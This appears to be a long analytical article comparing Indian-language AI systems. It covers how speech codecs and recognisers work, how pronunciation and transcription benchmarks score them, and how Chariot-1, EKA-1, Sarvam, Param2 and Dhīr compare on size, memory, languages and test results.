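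The codec divides a recording into short frames, say 25 per second, and turns each frame into a list of numbers. It then finds the closest match in a codebook, a fixed list of perhaps 1,024 typical patterns, and keeps only the match's position as a code. One match gives a crude copy, so the codec looks up the leftover difference in a second codebook, and repeats this with further codebooks until it has, for example, eight codes per frame. One second of speech is then 200 codes of 10 bits each, or 2,000 bits, compared with 384,000 bits for the original recording. A decoder turns the codes back into sound.

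A language model can use the codes as tokens. For text-to-speech, each training example is a sentence followed by the codes of someone reading it, and the model learns to predict the codes from the sentence. For speech recognition, the audio comes first and the text second. Many recognisers skip the codebooks and give the model each frame's list of numbers directly, because replacing the list with the nearest codebook entry loses detail and only the model's output has to come from a fixed vocabulary.

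A recogniser of this kind can use what a language model has learned from text. After *mujhe ek kap* ("I'd like a cup of"), an unclear word starting with *chā-* is much more likely to be *chāy* (tea) than *chābī* (key). Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Audio* describes a recogniser that the company made by extending a three-billion-parameter language model.

The drawback is that a model good at predicting plausible text can produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026), a large test of speech recognition in Indian languages, includes a two-second clip of someone saying the name of the actor Amitabh Bachchan. xAI's model Grok transcribed it as "I am David Chen". Speech generators built this way have a similar weakness and sometimes skip or repeat words.

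Such a model must generate speech in real time, which limits its size. At 25 frames per second, it has 40 milliseconds to produce each frame. In February, Chariot was developing a model with eight billion parameters. A dense model of that size takes up 16 GB, so reading all its parameters once per frame requires a memory bandwidth of 400 GB per second. Predicting each frame's eight codes in separate passes would raise that to 3,200 GB per second, close to the limit of a common data-centre chip. Developers often avoid this by having the large model predict only the first code and a much smaller model predict the rest.

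Chariot probably uses some version of this approach, given Sarthi's description of a single backbone, but the launch coverage doesn't explain how its models represent sound.

### Whether speech and text share a model

According to Faisal, Chariot-1 is one system that writes text, speaks and transcribes. The ministry's two-model account, as IANS reported it, leaves out recognition.

In its October release, published in Odisha Diary, the company names a "foundation speech model" as the basis of the recogniser, which is closer to the ministry's account. It would have little reason to name a separate speech model if it used one model for everything. Chariot most likely has one speech model, adapted for recognition and probably also for reading aloud, and a language model with a similar architecture but its own parameters.

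A voice assistant can use separate models or a single one. With separate models, the recogniser transcribes the caller's question, the language model generates an answer and the speech model reads it out. The delays add up, and an early mistake affects every later step. If the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the language model answers the wrong question. The text also leaves out the caller's tone of voice. A single model could go from speech to speech and avoid these problems, but many businesses prefer separate steps because they can check the written answer before the customer hears it.

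It is also unclear whether the speech models use IndicShift. IANS reported that Chariot integrated its three innovations into the training of "Chariot-1 models", without separating speech from text. A shared alphabet could help with pronunciation because matching letters usually have similar sounds, so a model could apply what it learned from Hindi recordings to Odia. It would still have to learn the exceptions. The word for "city" has the same three letters in both languages, but Hindi speakers say *nagar*, dropping the final vowel that Odia speakers pronounce.

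### Reading dates, prices and abbreviations aloud

Much everyday text can't be read out letter by letter. In *PolyNorm*, Wong, Alshehri and colleagues define text normalisation as converting written forms into their standard spoken equivalents. Chariot's term for this is verbalisation.

An American would read the English sentence "Dr. Rao paid $4.99 on 03/04" as "Doctor Rao paid four dollars ninety-nine on March fourth", while an Indian reader would usually take the date to be the third of April. In an address, "Dr." could mean "Drive". The right reading depends on the rest of the sentence and on who is listening.

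A Hindi example is मीटिंग 15/08 को 2:30 बजे है ("The meeting is on 15 August at 2:30"). A natural reading is *mīṭing pandrah agast ko ḍhāī baje hai*. Hindi has a special word, *ḍhāī*, for two and a half, and a voice that read 2:30 digit by digit would sound foreign. The same word appears in prices, so ₹2.5 लाख (250,000 rupees) becomes *ḍhāī lākh rupaye*. Hindi numbers are also irregular up to 99. Unlike the English "forty-seven", *saintālīs* has to be learned separately from *chālīs* (40) and *sāt* (7).

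Developers traditionally wrote rules for all this. Wong and colleagues note that such rules can be very accurate but take a lot of engineering and are hard to extend to languages with few resources. They instead show a general language model a few examples and have it rewrite the text before it goes to the speech model. A live phone conversation may leave no time for that extra step, so the speech model has to handle raw text.

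### What the score above 97% measures

According to Faisal, Chariot's team reports over 97% "verbalisation accuracy" on the Async TTS Pronunciation Benchmark, which has 1,029 sentences containing 2,251 items of non-standard text in 42 categories. Async, formerly Podcastle, created the benchmark and also sells text-to-speech. *How Accurately Do Commercial Streaming Text-To-Speech Models Pronounce Non-Standard Text?*, Async's paper, compares four models. Async (2025) announced that its own Flash v1.0 had come first. (The date should probably be 2026, since the announcement cites market figures for that year.) Async's win on its own test deserves some suspicion, but the company has published every recording and judgement, so competitors can check them.

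Async sends each sentence to a model's live-streaming service without rewriting it first. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that accepts audio, then transcribes the resulting speech and compares each item with a rulebook of acceptable readings. The two scores are the share of items that are correct and the share of sentences in which every item is correct.

Chariot's figure is probably the first of these, because Faisal mentions it together with the number of items. In that case, the model got at most 67 of the 2,251 items wrong. Even if all 67 were in different sentences, about 93.5% of the sentences would have no errors. If the figure is instead for whole sentences, Chariot did better still, with errors in at most 30 sentences.

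Expert linguists checked about 300 of Gemini's sentence judgements and overturned roughly 2.5%, all involving the same three sentences. Each time Gemini had been too strict, for example in rejecting "two hundred twelve" as a reading of the area code 212. A good model's reported score may therefore be slightly too low, and a one-point gap between two good models could come from a handful of debatable readings.

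Async gives 31 categories, and it is unclear why Chariot's number differs. Chariot may have counted every label in the data, including those for groups too small for Async to report separately, or it may have used a later version of the test. The overall score would not depend on how the items are grouped.

A more serious limitation is that Async's published examples are in English, and Async describes other languages as a future expansion in its announcement. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well Chariot-1 reads a price in Hindi or a phone number in Tamil, which is the work the government paid for. Async also isn't much of a rival in that market, since Hindi is the only Indian language among the 15 it lists for Flash v1.0.

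*TTS Robustness Benchmark* is an existing test that suits this purpose better. It covers English and the same ten Indian languages as Chariot-1 TTS, with seven categories of difficult text. It measures the character error rate, which for synthetic speech usually means transcribing the audio with a speech recogniser and counting the characters that differ from the intended text. The recogniser's mistakes inflate the result, especially in languages it handles badly, but they affect all the voices in a comparison.

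Faisal gives no competitor's score, so the 97% doesn't show that Chariot is ahead. It also doesn't measure how pleasant or natural the voice is. A flat, robotic voice could read every date correctly, and a Hindi voice with a strong American accent could pass if Gemini recognised the words.

Testers usually measure naturalness by playing two voices to listeners and asking which they prefer. In Voice Arena's *TTS Benchmark* (2026), a ranking from June, Google's Gemini won nearly 90% of its comparisons that had a clear winner, and ElevenLabs won 71%. Sarvam AI's Bulbul-V3 came third, ahead of OpenAI and Microsoft, though it took part in far fewer comparisons. Nearly 40% of all comparisons ended in a tie, which suggests that many voices now sound about equally good on ordinary sentences.

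Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* measures naturalness and correctness separately. Listeners vote on which voice they prefer, while human reviewers check pronunciation on a fixed set of sentences without knowing which model they are hearing. The pronunciation test uses a US English voice, so, like Async's, it doesn't cover Indian speech. Testing the promise of "superhuman" quality that came with the government's original support for Gan AI would require a preference test with native listeners in each of the ten languages.

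### Why live transcription is harder

According to Odisha Diary, Chariot's October release claims that its real-time speech recogniser, Chariot-1-ASR Realtime, is more accurate than every rival tested, including systems that receive the full recording before they transcribe any of it.

A system with the full recording can use later words to work out earlier ones. If someone says "I need" and then a sound that could be "to" or "two", the next word, such as "leave" or "tickets", shows which was meant. A live system has to choose before it hears that word or wait for it. Numbers often cause this problem in Hindi, as they do in English. As a caller says *do sau pachās* (250), a live system may reasonably write 2, then 200, then 250.

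Developers can allow a longer delay to improve accuracy. IANS's *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages* (2026) describes a live recogniser that adjusts the delay for each word according to its difficulty. Sarvam AI offers Saaras V3 in "Accurate", "Balanced" and "Fast" modes. According to Sarvam AI's *Introducing Saaras V3*, the model produces partial transcripts while the person is still talking.

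A claim about live accuracy should therefore state the system's delay, since a system that waits two seconds has a much easier task than one that waits a fifth of a second. It should also state which transcript the tester scored. A system that may correct its earlier words, and is scored only on the final version, can have nearly as much context as one with the full recording, particularly for short clips. The clips in Voice of India last 6.3 seconds on average, so even a one-second delay gives a live system a considerable share of the words that follow.

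Chariot's claim is still plausible, because a live system with good Indian training data could easily beat a foreign one that waits for the end of a sentence. Waiting removes only some errors, while the gaps between recognisers on Indian speech can be huge. On Tamil phone calls, OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe made more than four times as many errors as Sarvam Audio, according to Josh Talks.

According to the release's headline, this lead covers the "10 most spoken Indian languages". Chariot's text-to-speech model supports Punjabi, which was not among the top ten in the 2011 census, but lacks Urdu, which was. Either the two models cover different languages or the headline counts Hindi and Urdu together, which would be reasonable for speech, since they sound similar in everyday conversation.

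### Counting errors when languages mix

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the transcript with a correct version, counts the wrong, missing and added words, and divides the total by the number of words in the correct version.

Suppose someone says मेरा office कल से बंद है ("My office has been closed since yesterday"), and the recogniser writes मेरा ऑफिस कल बंद है. The correct version has six words. The scoring program counts one wrong word, because "office" is in Devanagari instead of Latin letters, and one missing word, से. The word error rate (WER) is 2/6, or 33%.

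A Hindi reader would accept either spelling of "office", so only the missing से is a real mistake. Without it, the sentence means "My office is closed tomorrow", since *kal* can mean yesterday or tomorrow. Ordinary WER counts both differences equally.

Voice of India, the test behind the David Chen example, handles this by accepting several spellings. Josh Talks, an Indian media company, built it with AI4Bharat and IIT Madras from unscripted phone conversations in 15 languages. Native-speaking linguists list the valid ways to write each word, such as "office", ऑफिस and ऑफ़िस. The name Amitabh Bachchan has 48 accepted spellings, because the first word can be written in six ways and the second in eight. The test compares the transcript with the closest valid version. In the example above, only the missing से counts as an error, so the error rate falls to 1/6, or 17%.

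This measure is called the orthographically informed word error rate (OI-WER). It also accepts different ways to write a number, such as पांच सौ, 500 and ५००. The linguists prepare the lists before any testing, so the same transcript always gets the same score. Scoring with a language model may not be this consistent. Josh Talks reports that OI-WER is about 2 to 6 points lower than ordinary WER.

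OI-WER also accepts a colloquial word in place of a formal one with the same meaning, such as वो for वे ("they"). This choice is debatable. It is fine for a customer-service call, but a court might need a witness's exact words.

Josh Talks tested 16 recognisers. Below are the OI-WER percentages of three of them in the ten languages of Chariot-1 TTS, with averages calculated from the individual results:

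| Language | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o Transcribe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 5.0 | 6.0 | 34.0 |
| Bengali | 6.0 | 8.5 | 44.8 |
| Marathi | 9.4 | 10.7 | 55.6 |
| Punjabi | 11.2 | 14.4 | 70.1 |
| Gujarati | 12.8 | 15.8 | 98.2 |
| Odia | 14.0 | 20.9 | 72.5 |
| Tamil | 14.2 | 15.7 | 64.2 |
| Kannada | 16.3 | 19.9 | 84.2 |
| Telugu | 18.2 | 21.9 | 69.3 |
| Malayalam | 18.9 | 21.7 | 97.0 |
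| Average | 12.6 | 15.6 | 69.0 |

An error rate can exceed 100% if a recogniser adds many words that weren't spoken. The smaller GPT-4o Mini Transcribe reached 296% in Gujarati, or nearly three errors for every word spoken.

Even the error rate for a single language is an average over very different speakers. In an illustration from Josh Talks, a system with a 20% error rate in Tamil has a rate of 10% in Chennai and 60% to 80% in the far south. To keep city speakers from dominating the results, the testers divided India into 139 regional clusters and sampled each in proportion to its population. Error rates also varied with sound quality, and were about twice as high on the worst quarter of the recordings as on the best.

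### How several recognisers can all come first

Chariot is one of many developers to report a lead in speech recognition:

| Recogniser | Reported lead | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chariot-1-ASR Realtime | Ahead of every rival tested, including Google and ElevenLabs | Ten Indian languages |
| Prisma v2.5, from Gnani.ai | Ahead of Sarvam AI and ElevenLabs | Indian speech |
| Sarvam Audio | First of 16 | Voice of India |
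| Gemini 3 Pro | First of six | Tamil part of FLEURS |
| Muse Voice Transcribe, from Meta | First on 1 September 2026 | Artificial Analysis's ranking of live recognisers |

Business Today's *Gnani AI launches Prisma v2.5, claims better accuracy than Sarvam, ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that Gnani.ai trained Prisma v2.5 on 14 million hours of its own recordings in 12 languages, including regional dialects, background noise and switches between languages. Sarvam AI cites over a million hours for Saaras V3. Both figures are the companies' own claims, and they don't show which model is more accurate, since a smaller amount of carefully transcribed speech can be more useful for training than a larger amount with automatic transcripts.

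All five claims could be true. Part of the explanation is the choice of recordings. FLEURS, a public test set, consists of people reading prepared sentences in good conditions. On its Tamil recordings, Josh Talks found 11.4% errors for Gemini 3 Pro and 14.2% for Sarvam Audio. On phone calls, Gemini's rate rose to 15.7% while Sarvam Audio's stayed at 14.2%. By these figures, a Tamil test would put Gemini ahead if more than about 35% of it were read speech, and Sarvam Audio ahead otherwise. (This is only approximate, because the FLEURS figures are ordinary WER and the phone figures are OI-WER.)

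Josh Talks concludes that developers have tuned their models to FLEURS, whose recordings are public. This may be true, but phone calls are also noisier and more spontaneous, so error rates would probably rise even without tuning. The ranking of the six systems in the Tamil comparison also changed little between the tests. Sarvam Audio moved from fourth to first, and the other five stayed in the same order.

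*Vividh-ASR*, a paper from Adalat AI, which makes transcription software for Indian courts, describes a speech recognition test for Hindi and Malayalam. After Adalat AI changed how it trained a 244-million-parameter version of OpenAI's Whisper, the model beat publicly available models up to six times its size on that test.

The choice of languages can also change the result. Sarvam Audio beat Gemini 3 Pro in all ten languages in the table above, but Gemini made fewer errors in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. A test of north Indian regional languages might have had a different winner.

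A company's claimed lead depends on which competitors it tests against. Chariot's headline names foreign companies, but some of the strongest speech recognisers for Indian languages are Indian. If Chariot's comparison left out Prisma v2.5, Chariot and Gnani.ai could both be right without either having beaten the other. Sarvam AI reports a WER of about 19% for Saaras V3 on IndicVoices, a collection of Indian speech that includes conversations, but this figure can't be compared with rates from other tests.

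Several Indian competitors also cover more languages than Chariot's ten. Saaras V3 handles all 22 scheduled languages and English. Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026) reported in September that a centre at IIT Madras had worked with AI4Bharat on models for speech recognition, speech generation, translation and reading text from images. The speech recognition model, Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-core*, covers 25 Indian languages, and anyone who accepts its conditions can download it. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) presents an open-source model for 65 Indian languages and dialects, many of which previously had no publicly available recogniser.

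There is also an open model for live transcription, ARTPARK-IISc's *SraVaani-0.5-live*, which covers 63 languages and dialects. It stores its calculations from earlier audio, so it only has to process new sound as it arrives. Chariot, or anyone with access to its recogniser, could run both models on the same recordings with the same delay.

Downloadable models are easy to compare in this way. Gnani AI's *Gnani Prisma v2.5* instead offers access through an online service, but outsiders can still test it by sending recordings. The Voice of India test could be fairer than any company's own comparison, because Josh Talks keeps its main recordings private so that no developer can train on them. Chariot's recogniser would need an average error rate below Sarvam Audio's 12.6% to lead the April results in the ten languages of Chariot-1 TTS, and it would have to do so while transcribing live.

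## How Chariot-1 compares with other models for Indian languages

Chariot-1 can't yet be compared with other language models on accuracy, the most useful measure, because no test scores for its language model or downloadable weights (the trained parameters) appear to be public. It can still be compared on size, efficiency, languages and availability. The table uses Chariot's largest model.

| Model | Developer | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Languages | Downloadable weights |
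| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chariot-1 | Chariot | November 2026 | 10.7 billion | 4 billion | Unclear | Unclear for text | None announced |
| Sarvam-30B | Sarvam AI | February 2026 | 30 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | English and 22 Indian | Yes |
| Sarvam-105B | Sarvam AI | February 2026 | 105 billion | About 10 billion | 12 trillion | English and 22 Indian | Yes |
| Param2 | BharatGen | February 2026 | 17 billion | 2.4 billion | Unclear | English and 22 Indian | Yes |
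| EKA-1 | Soket AI | November 2026 | 26.3 billion | 3.6 billion | 6.5 trillion | English and 22 Indian | Yes |
| Dhīr 2B and 5B | ZenteiQ | November 2026 | 2 and 5 billion | Unclear | Unclear | English and ten Indian | Possibly, through a government site |

The IndiaAI Mission released EKA-1 and Dhīr three weeks before Chariot-1, on 3 November according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026). The active parameter counts for Sarvam-30B and Param2 come from *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper about a Tamil language model. The training totals for Sarvam AI's models come from a summary on the developer site daily.dev.

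Makhana Mornings reported about 7.5 trillion training tokens for EKA-1, while Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* gives 6.5 trillion for pre-training. The higher number may include the two further stages in which Soket AI trained the model to handle longer texts.

Chariot differs from the other models in the last column. In the official statement, as IANS reported it, "open source" describes IndicShift and not the models. A hospital can download EKA-1 and run it on its own machines, and a researcher can test it without asking Soket AI. Chariot's customers will have to rely on whatever service or app its developer offers, unless the developer publishes the weights later.

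### Memory and computation

Chariot's largest model has the fewest total parameters of the five large models in the table, but it uses more parameters per token than any of the others except Sarvam-105B. The memory figures below assume 4 bits per parameter, plus the one-third overhead used in the earlier Chariot estimates.

| Model | Memory at 4 bits | Share of parameters active |
| --- | --- | --- |
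| Chariot-1 | 7.1 GB | 37% |
| Param2 | 11.3 GB | 14% |
| EKA-1 | 17.5 GB | 14% |
| Sarvam-30B | 20 GB | 8% |
| Sarvam-105B | 70 GB | 10% |

A 16 GB laptop suits Chariot's model and could also hold Param2 if little else was running. The other three models need a more powerful computer.

In a data centre the advantage shifts to Chariot's rivals. Thousands of customers can share one copy of the weights, so memory matters less and the computation for each token matters more. Param2 needs 40% less computation per token than Chariot's model, so for the same bill a company could generate roughly two thirds more text with it, if both models used the chips equally well. (The gap with Sarvam-30B is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because Sarvam AI's count of active parameters leaves out the vocabulary tables.)

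A low total parameter count also limits how many facts a model can store. Experts that are inactive for most tokens still hold facts that the model occasionally needs, such as the date of a treaty or the name of a district. With 10.7 billion parameters, Chariot has less room for such facts than a 26-billion-parameter model that uses the same amount of computation per token. Its design suits laptops better than a service that has to answer questions on every subject.

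### What two Indian-language tests ask

MILU, a test from AI4Bharat, measures that kind of knowledge. It consists of multiple-choice questions, largely from Indian competitive exams, in English and ten Indian languages. These happen to be the same eleven languages as those of Chariot-1 TTS. The questions cover school subjects such as science and history as well as local culture and law. A simple question in the style of MILU, made up for illustration, would be:

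गरबा किस राज्य का लोकनृत्य है? ("Garba is a folk dance of which state?")
(a) Assam (b) Gujarat (c) Maharashtra (d) Rajasthan

The model has to understand the Hindi and know that garba comes from Gujarat. A model that learned its Hindi mostly from translated American web pages might understand the Hindi but not know where garba comes from.

On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 50% therefore means that it can answer about a third of the questions without guessing.

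XQuAD-IN tests reading comprehension. The model gets a passage and a question in an Indian language, and the answer is in the passage. For example, a Tamil passage might say that a bridge opened in 1934 and closed after a flood in 1968, and the question might be "When did the bridge close?" The model doesn't need prior knowledge of the bridge, but it has to pick the right year.

Soket AI ran both tests on EKA-1 and seven other open-weight (downloadable) models of similar size. The column for known answers is calculated from the MILU scores with the formula above.

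| Model | MILU | Answers known | XQuAD-IN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse-Glimmer | 72.6% | 63% | 90.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (Google) | 69.6% | 59% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 57.4% | 43% | 80.2% |
| EKA-1 | 49.9% | 33% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 49.3% | 32% | 86.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (Z.ai) | 48.5% | 31% | 84.6% |
| Sarvam-30B | 48.3% | 31% | 62.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano (NVIDIA) | 45.0% | 27% | 64.2% |

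EKA-1 came fourth on both tests. On MILU, only 1.6 points separate it from Sarvam-30B in seventh place, so wording the prompts differently could reorder these models. The gap above EKA-1 is much larger, with Gemma answering nearly twice as many questions correctly.

Gemma is also the best comparison for Chariot, since the "A4B" in its name stands for 4 billion active parameters, the same number as in Chariot's largest model. Gemma has about two and a half times as many parameters in total, so Chariot could reasonably score lower on MILU. The difference in total parameters should matter less on XQuAD-IN.

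The same reasoning applies to Chariot's smallest model. With 745 million parameters, it would probably do little better than guessing on hard exam questions, but it might still find an answer in a document that the user supplies. A phone assistant that explains the deadline in a government notice mainly needs the second ability.

### EKA-1

Soket AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, published EKA-1's weights around the time it raised $27 million, according to Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026). The company designed the model for mathematics, programming, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Its chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, described the model to IANS as tailored to Indian banking, financial services and cybersecurity.

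Work of this kind produces very long texts, which are a problem for ordinary models. For each attention layer, the program stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, so a longer text uses more memory and makes each new token slower to generate.

EKA-1 has attention in only 6 of its 52 layers. Another 23 are Mamba-2 layers, which keep a running summary of the text. The summary stays the same size as the text grows but loses detail, so the model uses its attention layers to find exact passages far back. Each of the remaining 23 layers has 128 small experts, and a router picks six of them for each token.

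The attention layers are also unusually economical. Each one stores 320 numbers per token. For a text of 65,536 tokens (the "64K" that EKA-1 can handle), that comes to

6 × 320 × 65,536 × 2 bytes ≈ 252 MB

The Mamba layers' summaries bring the total to about 280 MB for each text. If those 23 layers used the same kind of attention instead, the total would be about 1.2 GB, and a server handles many texts at once.

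In Soket AI's speed tests with 100 simultaneous requests, EKA-1 took only 23% longer per token when generating 64,000 tokens than when generating 1,000. At the longer length, it produced three times as much text per second as Sarvam-30B. The advantage would be smaller in a short exchange with a customer, because the model has little earlier text to store. Chariot hasn't described its attention layers in the launch coverage, so Chariot-1's speed on long documents is hard to predict.

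EKA-1's other scores are mixed. It came first of the eight models on HumanEval, a programming test, with 95.1%, but sixth on MBPP, which also asks for short pieces of Python code. Gemma scored 95.5% on MBPP but only 34.8% on HumanEval. Such a large gap is unlikely on two similar tests, so the testing program probably misread some of Gemma's answers. EKA-1's first place is therefore weak evidence that it programs better than Gemma.

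EKA-1 came last on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. Soket AI says it has so far trained EKA-1 only to imitate good answers, while most of the competitors have also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for the good ones. This is a reasonable explanation for the scores on instructions and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. It explains less of the gap on MILU, because reinforcement learning adds few new facts about India.

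Soket AI also reported that its training took about 794,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training EKA-1 took about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, so each chip averaged roughly 49 trillion operations per second. The earlier estimate of 33,000 GPU hours for Chariot's largest model assumed 400 trillion per chip, which looks far too optimistic. At Soket AI's rate, training that model on two trillion tokens would take about 270,000 GPU hours, or seven times the average allocation from the IndiaAI Mission.

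Chariot may have used its chips more efficiently than Soket AI did. Its model probably has fewer and larger experts, judging by how many of its parameters are active, and chips handle a few large calculations more efficiently than many small ones. Still, EKA-1 is the only one of these Indian models with a published total, and that total suggests that Chariot needed either a large allocation or much less text.

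### Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B

Sarvam AI launched its two models in February 2026 and released the weights in March under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and modify them commercially. PIB values the Mission's financial and computing support for the company at about 247 crore rupees (2.47 billion).

Sarvam AI trained the models in a long general phase, a middle phase, and a final phase on long texts. The 105B model overtook the 30B early in training. The 105B was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the 30B on 16 trillion, but the 105B still needed roughly three times the computation because it has about four times as many active parameters.

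The company intends the 30B for practical jobs such as multilingual phone calls, during which the model may have to look up an order or book an appointment. The 105B is for harder work. Business Today (2026) reports that it can take in 128,000 tokens at once, twice EKA-1's limit.

On Tau 2 Bench, which simulates customer-service tasks, the 105B model did better than DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, according to Open Source For You (2026). All three date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how the 105B compares with models available in late 2026.

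The two companies' accounts differ most on Indian languages. Sarvam AI describes the 30B as state of the art in 22 Indian languages for its size, but in Soket AI's results it ranks seventh of eight on MILU and last on XQuAD-IN. Newer competitors explain only part of this difference. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B in August 2025, half a year before Sarvam AI's launch, and it scored 24 points higher than the 30B on XQuAD-IN with fewer parameters.

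One possible explanation is that the companies measured different things. Sarvam AI emphasises the quality of conversation, and a model can chat in natural, colloquial Tamil but still answer civil-service exam questions incorrectly. That would explain the MILU score, but not why a model that handles Indian languages well would fail to find more than a third of the answers in a passage it was given.

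A faulty test setup could plausibly explain that result. Soket AI used another language model to grade the XQuAD-IN answers and, as a competitor, had little reason to look for the settings that suit Sarvam-30B best. For example, if a length limit cut off Sarvam-30B's reasoning before it reached an answer, the grader would mark the answer wrong. Both companies' weights are public, so a third party could check this in a day or two.

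Sarvam AI is also planning a model with a trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it would occupy at least 500 GB, so only data centres could run it. With it, the company would compete with the large American and Chinese developers for the most demanding work, and hardly at all with Chariot's smaller models.

### Param2 and Dhīr

Among these developers with published figures, BharatGen, the consortium around IIT Bombay, has received the most public money. Its funding, reported in Daily Excelsior's *India’s Sovereign AI BharatGen Secures Rs. 988.6 Crore Under IndiaAI Mission*, is four times Sarvam AI's. The article also describes the consortium's earlier model, Param-1, which had 2.9 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens of English and Hindi.

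Param2 has 17 billion parameters and covers English and all 22 scheduled languages. Going from two languages to 23 is a big step because most of the new languages have far less text than Hindi. It is unclear how much text BharatGen used for Param2 or how it divided that text among the languages. The consortium hopes that organisations will use the model in government, education, healthcare and farming, according to Organiser's *India launches indigenous AI with Sarvam, Gnani.ai, BharatGen* (2026).

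Soket AI ran Param2 on its own servers for the speed tests but left it out of the published accuracy comparison, even though Param2 is the closest of the large Indian models to Chariot in total size.

Dhīr is a more direct competitor to Chariot's small models. ZenteiQ built both versions of Dhīr to run offline on phones and other devices, and to answer from documents the user provides. IANS lists defence, government, industry and education as the intended customers, particularly where connections are poor or data is sensitive. The official statement mentions AIKosh, the Mission's site for sharing data and models, as a way to distribute both Dhīr and EKA-1.

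At 4 bits, Dhīr 5B would take up about 3.3 GB including overhead, so it would fit on an 8 GB laptop. Chariot has no mid-sized model for such a machine. Its smallest model, with 745 million parameters, needs about 0.5 GB, compared with 1.3 GB for Dhīr 2B. This difference matters on a cheap phone that has only 3 or 4 GB of memory for everything.

Models for a single language are another option at this size. *Agaram 2.5B* presents a model trained from scratch mainly for Tamil and mentions a smaller one, Tamil-800M, trained on 4 billion Tamil tokens. Tamil-800M has 653 million parameters, close to the size of Chariot's smallest model, and can use all of them for Tamil. But 4 billion tokens is very little text, and a model that knows only Tamil can't learn chemistry from English or follow a customer who switches between the two languages. A multilingual model has less capacity for each language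 but can learn from far more text.

### Ten languages or twenty-two

Chariot-1 TTS covers ten of India's 22 scheduled languages. The other twelve are listed below, with the number of people who gave each as their mother tongue in the 2011 census.

| Language | Speakers in India | Usual script |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urdu | 50.8 million | Perso-Arabic |
| Assamese | 15.3 million | Bengali-Assamese |
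| Maithili | 13.6 million | Devanagari |
| Santali | 7.4 million | Ol Chiki |
| Kashmiri | 6.8 million | Perso-Arabic |
| Nepali | 2.9 million | Devanagari |
| Sindhi | 2.8 million | Perso-Arabic or Devanagari |
| Dogri | 2.6 million | Devanagari |
| Konkani | 2.3 million | Devanagari |
| Manipuri | 1.8 million | Meetei Mayek |
| Bodo | 1.5 million | Devanagari |
| Sanskrit | About 25,000 | Devanagari |

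Together these languages had about 108 million speakers in 2011, or 9% of the population. Chariot's ten languages account for 88%, though they are fewer than half of the languages. Urdu speakers make up nearly half of the 108 million. Urdu is also the easiest to add for speech, because a Hindi voice could read most of it if another program first converted the spelling.

For a private company, the return on each additional language falls quickly. Adding Bodo would reach another 0.1% of the population and might take as much work as Odia, with far fewer recordings to start from. But a government has other obligations, since a Santali speaker has the same right to a pension as a Hindi speaker and is probably more likely to need a service that reads forms aloud.

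Chariot's text model may cover more than ten Indian languages. The official statement lists languages only for speech, and Faisal counts 11, including English, for the whole system. But IndicShift covers three more scripts than the ten Indian languages need, and Chariot had little reason to add them unless it expected its models to process text in them. The best guess is that the text model is strongest in the same 11 languages and was trained on some text in others.

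That would put Chariot closer to its rivals than the language counts of 10 and 22 suggest, because support for a language can mean several things. At minimum, it means that the tokenizer has entries for the script, but the model may still have learned little of the language. Sarvam AI's tokenizer covers all 22 languages, but the company devoted a substantial part of its training budget to the ten most widely spoken. A user who writes to Sarvam-30B in Dogri may get an answer closer to Hindi.

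MILU includes none of the twelve languages in the table, so a developer can advertise 22 languages and publish a good MILU score without having shown that the model works in Kashmiri or Manipuri.

### Global models, and the case for small local ones

Around the time of the February launches, Tech Observer's *IndiaAI Mission launches four sovereign AI models for Indian languages* reported that the Indian models outperformed global rivals in tests of Indian languages. By November this was no longer true of the models Soket AI compared. The top three on MILU were all general-purpose foreign models, and even the small model OpenAI had released 15 months earlier matched the two Indian ones. The largest commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are probably further ahead, since they have many more parameters to store facts in. GPT-4o already scored a little over 70% on MILU in 2024.

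Foreign developers are also working on the shortage of text in Indian languages. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports using a Google model to translate English documents into twelve Indian languages, which produced about 2.5 trillion tokens, about 225 billion of them in Latin letters. NVIDIA generated another 327 billion tokens in ten smaller languages. The total is more than half the number of tokens BharatGen used to train Param-1 in English and Hindi.

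Text translated from English can teach a model to discuss photosynthesis in Odia, but it can't teach the model about an Odia festival that the English text never mentions. The new model also learns the translating model's errors, which are likely to be most common in the languages with the least natural text to correct them. Indian developers could still have an advantage if they collect material that exists only in Indian languages, such as local newspapers, court records and recorded conversations. Chariot could combine this material with NVIDIA's translations, which NVIDIA intends other developers to use.

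Low cost is a good reason to use small models, even if they know less. A shop's ordering assistant needs to understand "two kilos of the same rice as last time" in Marathi, but it doesn't need the knowledge to pass a civil-service exam. A model with 2 or 4 billion active parameters can probably handle such orders for a small fraction of the price of a leading model. If it runs on the customer's phone, there is no charge per token, and it keeps working without a signal.

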